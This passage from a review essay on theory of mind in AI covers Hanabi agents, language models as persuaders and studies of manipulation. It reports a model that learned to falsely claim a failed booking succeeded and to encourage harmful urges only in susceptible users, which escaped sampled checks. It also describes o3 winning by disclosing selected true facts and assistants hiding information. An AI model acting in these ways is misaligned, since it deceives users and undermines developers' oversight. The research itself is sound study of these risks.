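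The gap can be near zero even when hints carry extra information. The rule-based AIs mostly played cards that were certain to fit, and for those cards the gap is zero whatever the partner meant. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. The human pairs had a larger gap than the Level 5 agents but averaged about 18.5 points, compared with the agents' 24.16.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examines which conventions produce the gap. About three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from one rule, that a card whose colour the partner has just named is playable. People follow this rule too, with almost the same gap. People and the agents differ mainly in their use of hints that point to one card but mean another, as in the finesse. When people played a card they had no hint about, right after a colour hint about a different card, the play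 was predicted to fail 69.6% of the time but failed only 5.7% of the time. Agents at every level rarely made such plays. Adding more levels may not change this, because each level builds on how the one below uses hints, and a hint about one card never comes to mean "play the other one".

### Language models at the table

Language models have read a great deal about how people communicate, so they might not need to invent codes. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five, using three set-ups:

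- **Watson** gives the model the state of the game and what hints have directly revealed.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice and an instruction to work out probabilities.
- **Mycroft** takes the list away, and the model has to keep its own notes from turn to turn, much as a person would.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The scoring was lenient, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points. In the Mycroft set-up, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than in Sherlock, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 lower. Hanabi scores therefore partly reflect how well a language model keeps track of the game, which is a different skill from understanding a partner.

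Mixed teams did much better than earlier self-play results would suggest. In the Mycroft set-up, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, with no collapse like SAD's. This test covered only one pair of models. They may have worked together because they share conventions learned from human writing, or because they rely too little on conventions for differences to matter.

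Results from Fukushima and colleagues partly support the second reading. In games completed by April 2026, they paired GPT-5.4 with a rule-based partner that treats hints as instructions. On 96% of its plays, GPT-5.4 chose a card that was certain to fit. Yet its own hints carried extra meaning, since the partner that acted on them had a gap of 24.7 points. These games stopped after 30 rounds, so their scores can't be compared with those of full games. The models Ramesh and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

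In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure mentalizing separately from the game score. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected its partner to interpret the hint. The partner wrote down its actual interpretation, and another language model judged how well the two players' answers matched. Across 14 models, skill at inferring the reason for a partner's hint correlated more strongly with the game score (0.76) than skill at predicting how a partner would interpret one's own hint (0.58). Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so these correlations don't show that reading intentions causes higher scores.

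### Partners that play like people

Testing agents with real people is slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built artificial partners that play like people. They trained a network to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for departing from the human style. The finished partners picked the same move as the human player 63% of the time in games they hadn't seen.

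Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning, trained without any human games, averaged 21.04 points with these partners, close to the 22.76 they scored among themselves. Other-Play averaged 13.91. Agents trained to cooperate with an imitation of people reached 19.41 when the imitation was built from the challenge's 1,858 public two-player games, and 22.59 when it was built from the full collection. A good theory of how people reason can thus make up for a shortage of human data, at least in a game with simple rules.

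DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the human conventions. Both averages come from only 100 games, at least half of which scored zero. Even when told the conventions, the model couldn't apply them reliably. With three players, it averaged over 14 points and beat every other method tested, though Off-Belief Learning wasn't among them. These rankings have not been confirmed with real people, and the partners imitate players who learned a particular set of conventions.

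### A shared goal and no reason to lie

Hanabi tests inference about beliefs and intentions, but not about values, so an agent could play it perfectly without knowing how to find out what someone wants. Ben already knows that Ann wants the team to score, so when she gives a strange hint, he can work backwards from it to what she must have seen. An assistant watching the woman open the wrong cupboard doesn't know which drink she wants or what she believes.

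Nobody in Hanabi gains by deceiving a partner, so a player can safely assume that every hint is meant to help. Yet the finesse works because Ann predicts, and relies on, Cara's false belief about her own card. This is harmless because Cara wants the result as much as Ann does, but the same prediction would be just as useful to someone who wanted Cara to lose.

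## Persuasion experiments: better helpers or better manipulators

Manipulation is the use of selective, false or non-rational means to influence people towards a choice they would not make if fully informed. Ann's hint in Hanabi doesn't manipulate Cara, because Cara would have played the same card with full information. But in persuasion, the two sides often want different things.

Street expects mentalizing to both help with alignment and create risks. A system that can tell how much a user knows could explain things at the right level for her. It could also leave out facts she won't notice are missing, or please her at the expense of her long-term goals. For example, a voter may want the best candidate for her community but prefer answers that never challenge her political biases. A 2026 research agenda on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, offers the untested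 idea that mentalizing may favour defence, because spotting bad intent is easier than keeping up a deception.

### Two true facts

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to talk a target into one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

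Suppose the target likes all three things, and gives a proposal one point for each rise it knows about and minus one for each fall. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that B speeds up development and raises trust, or that C lowers safety. Its scores could then look like this:

| Proposal | At the start | After hearing about A's speed and C's safety | Knowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
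| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A persuader who wants A should disclose those two facts and keep quiet about B. Both facts are true, but the target ends up with a proposal it would reject if it knew everything. A helper with the same knowledge would tell the target about B.

Guessing rarely works. A persuader who discloses six facts at random, perhaps repeating some, has a 22% chance, or (7/9)^6, of avoiding both facts about B. If they do, they have a 34% chance of having mentioned both useful facts, so they win about 7.5% of the time overall. Disclosing more or fewer facts at random makes winning less likely.

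In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out by asking. The first experiment used a bot as the target. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers gave them, and in the third they used their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal:

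| Target | Condition | OpenAI's o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out for itself what the target believed and wanted. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts. In one published conversation, it told the bot that a fall in safety was a ten-point swing, although the game doesn't specify the size of any effect.

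With people as targets, o3's lead in the hidden condition could be due to chance in both experiments. Its leads in the revealed condition were statistically significant, but the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers had excluded another 65 games because the target's opening choice didn't match the values that person had given in a survey.

### Persuading without asking

In the hidden games against people with assigned values, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still won about half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that both o3 and the human persuaders would have won only 2% of the time if the bot had made the choice after the same conversations.

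People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered information and could give way to the persuader when two proposals scored equally, while the bot always kept its earlier choice. Their choices were better for them than the bot's would have been in 19% of games, and never worse. Even so, they seldom found the best proposal. They earned a dollar each time they did, and their bonuses averaged nine cents. When people used their own values, a persuader could also try to change those values, as when o3 argued to one person that tight safety controls often hide problems.

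Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their beliefs and desires. The evidence supports this, but knowing those beliefs and desires may still help. When persuading a bot, o3 succeeded 6% of the time when the bot's beliefs and desires were hidden and 65% when they were revealed. The benefit with real people is less certain. The rise from 51% to 66% could be due to chance, and the rise from 43% to 94% is no longer significant when the excluded games are added back. Whether this knowledge helps matters because an assistant that remembers months of conversations with a user is closer to the revealed condition than to the hidden one.

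The 6% is also weak evidence about what models can't do. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, limited working memory or the bot's unnatural unhelpfulness could explain it. The human games against the bot came from their earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which an older model, o1-preview, showed a similar pattern. But o3 itself dates from April 2025. Its weakness looks like the reluctance to ask questions that Dai and colleagues found in assistants, and developers are already training models to ask better questions to help people. The same training might well make them better at the hidden condition.

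Other experiments also show that language models can be persuasive. Moore and colleagues review studies in which conversations with a model changed people's views on policies and conspiracy theories, or influenced their consumer choices and charitable donations. In some, models persuaded people more effectively than humans did. These studies don't isolate mentalizing, because in an open conversation a model can also succeed with stock arguments, rhetoric or facts the listener hadn't heard.

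### Creating beliefs by moving a laptop

A system can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 600 tasks in which they had to give characters particular beliefs by moving them and various objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to take her and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combined several goals or involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

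GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. These success rates are calculated from the paper's statistics:

| | Tasks with only true beliefs | Tasks with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
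| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| People | 89% | 55% |

Slater and colleagues call the difference between the columns a positive signal, because models may turn out to be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. This is a weak reason for optimism, since people show the same pattern and still deceive one another. False beliefs are harder to produce because the system has to control what someone doesn't see, while a true belief only requires letting her watch. The difference therefore reflects how hard the tasks are and doesn't show whether a model would be reluctant to deceive.

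The gap also nearly disappears in the strongest model, as Slater and colleagues partly concede. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, was already as good as GPT-5 at producing true beliefs, so GPT-5 outperforms it only at producing false ones. The tests were simple, since the characters went wherever the model sent them without questioning why. The experiments also measured only ability, because the researchers set every goal.

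### Rewarded for a thumbs-up

A model can learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

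In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging the urge. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

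The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, and the signs of vulnerability were fairly obvious, so the model didn't need much skill at reading people. The experiment shows that training on approval can reward a model for working out who is easy to mislead. A model better at mentalizing could presumably identify these people from fainter signs.

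### When a helper hides things

The shared reward of an assistance game removes this motive, but an assistant may still have reasons to hide information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of what is going on. They identified three such reasons:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A woman wants to install a program that comes in ten versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it can't talk to her, its best option is to hide the ones that don't. This reason disappears if the assistant can tell her, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't.
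- **To learn what she wants.** The assistant wants to know whether she prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but both computers on offer have ordinary processors. It disguises one as the other kind to see which she picks. There is no need for this if they can talk to each other freely.
- **To prevent mistakes.** A long manual and a short summary both tell her which of two settings is better, but only the manual says by how much. She may choose better with the summary.

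The last reason follows from the noisily rational model. Suppose the worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. With β = 1, a woman who reads the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, so she averages 3.86. If she reads the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, so she averages 3.93. Better communication doesn't help here, because neither side knows anything the other can't find out. The summary's advantage disappears if she always chooses the better option. If she chooses much less reliably, with β = 0.1, she does better with the manual, averaging 2.60 compared with 2.39 for the summary.

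The summary and the shortened list don't count as manipulation, since they lead her to the choice she would make if fully informed. The disguised computer is harder to defend because she acts on a false belief. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. But few people know their assistant's strategy. Emmons and colleagues also doubt that free and perfectly clear communication is realistic.

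How much an assistant should hide depends on how well it thinks the person chooses. In a simulation with five products, when the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of them, in effect choosing for her. As in the off-switch game, an assistant that underestimated her judgement would take over needlessly.

### A shopper who bluffs

People can also mislead a system trying to infer what they want. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a seller who watches a shopper choose between an apple and an orange and then sets prices for her next purchase. The seller knows how far the shopper had to walk to each fruit and that the values she places on the two fruits add up to 10.

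Suppose the apple is worth 0.5 to her and the orange 9.5. The apple is 1 step away, the orange is 9 steps away, and each step subtracts 1 from her gain. If she ignores the seller, she walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges about that much, so she gains another 0.5 when she buys one. If she thinks ahead, she bluffs by taking the apple and loses 0.5. Almost anyone would take an apple that close, so the seller learns little and charges about 5 for each fruit. She then buys the orange and gains about 4.5. Bluffing earns her about 4 in total, compared with 1 for being honest.

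Alon and colleagues stress that mentalizing alone doesn't produce this deception. The deception also requires a conflict of interest, which assistance games and Hanabi leave out. The model also suggests that if people expect a system that learns from their behaviour to use its inferences against them, their behaviour becomes a worse guide to what they want.

A seller who expects the bluff ignores the shopper's choice and charges the same for both fruits whenever one is that close. A shopper who anticipates this can bluff successfully in only a few situations. This supports the idea that mentalizing favours defence, at least in a game where the seller knows exactly what the shopper is after and reasons one step further than she does.

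Suspicion can also hurt an agent. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulated overly cautious agents that saw trickery in an honest partner and did worse as a result. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) proposes that an agent should check whether its partner behaves as the agent's model predicts. If not, the agent stops relying on the model and switches to a fixed strategy that protects it from exploitation.

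People are less able to defend themselves than the seller. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reviews research finding that people are generally poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others are telling the truth. The MindGames bot shared this weakness, since it made no inference about why it was told about A and C but not B. A good Hanabi player would have wondered about the omission, and a truthful answer to one question about B would have exposed the trick. But a person has to suspect that her assistant has a goal of its own before she thinks to ask, and the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment had no sign that theirs did. Defence looks more promising when a second AI system monitors the conversation for her, provided it can read the assistant at least as well as the assistant can read her.
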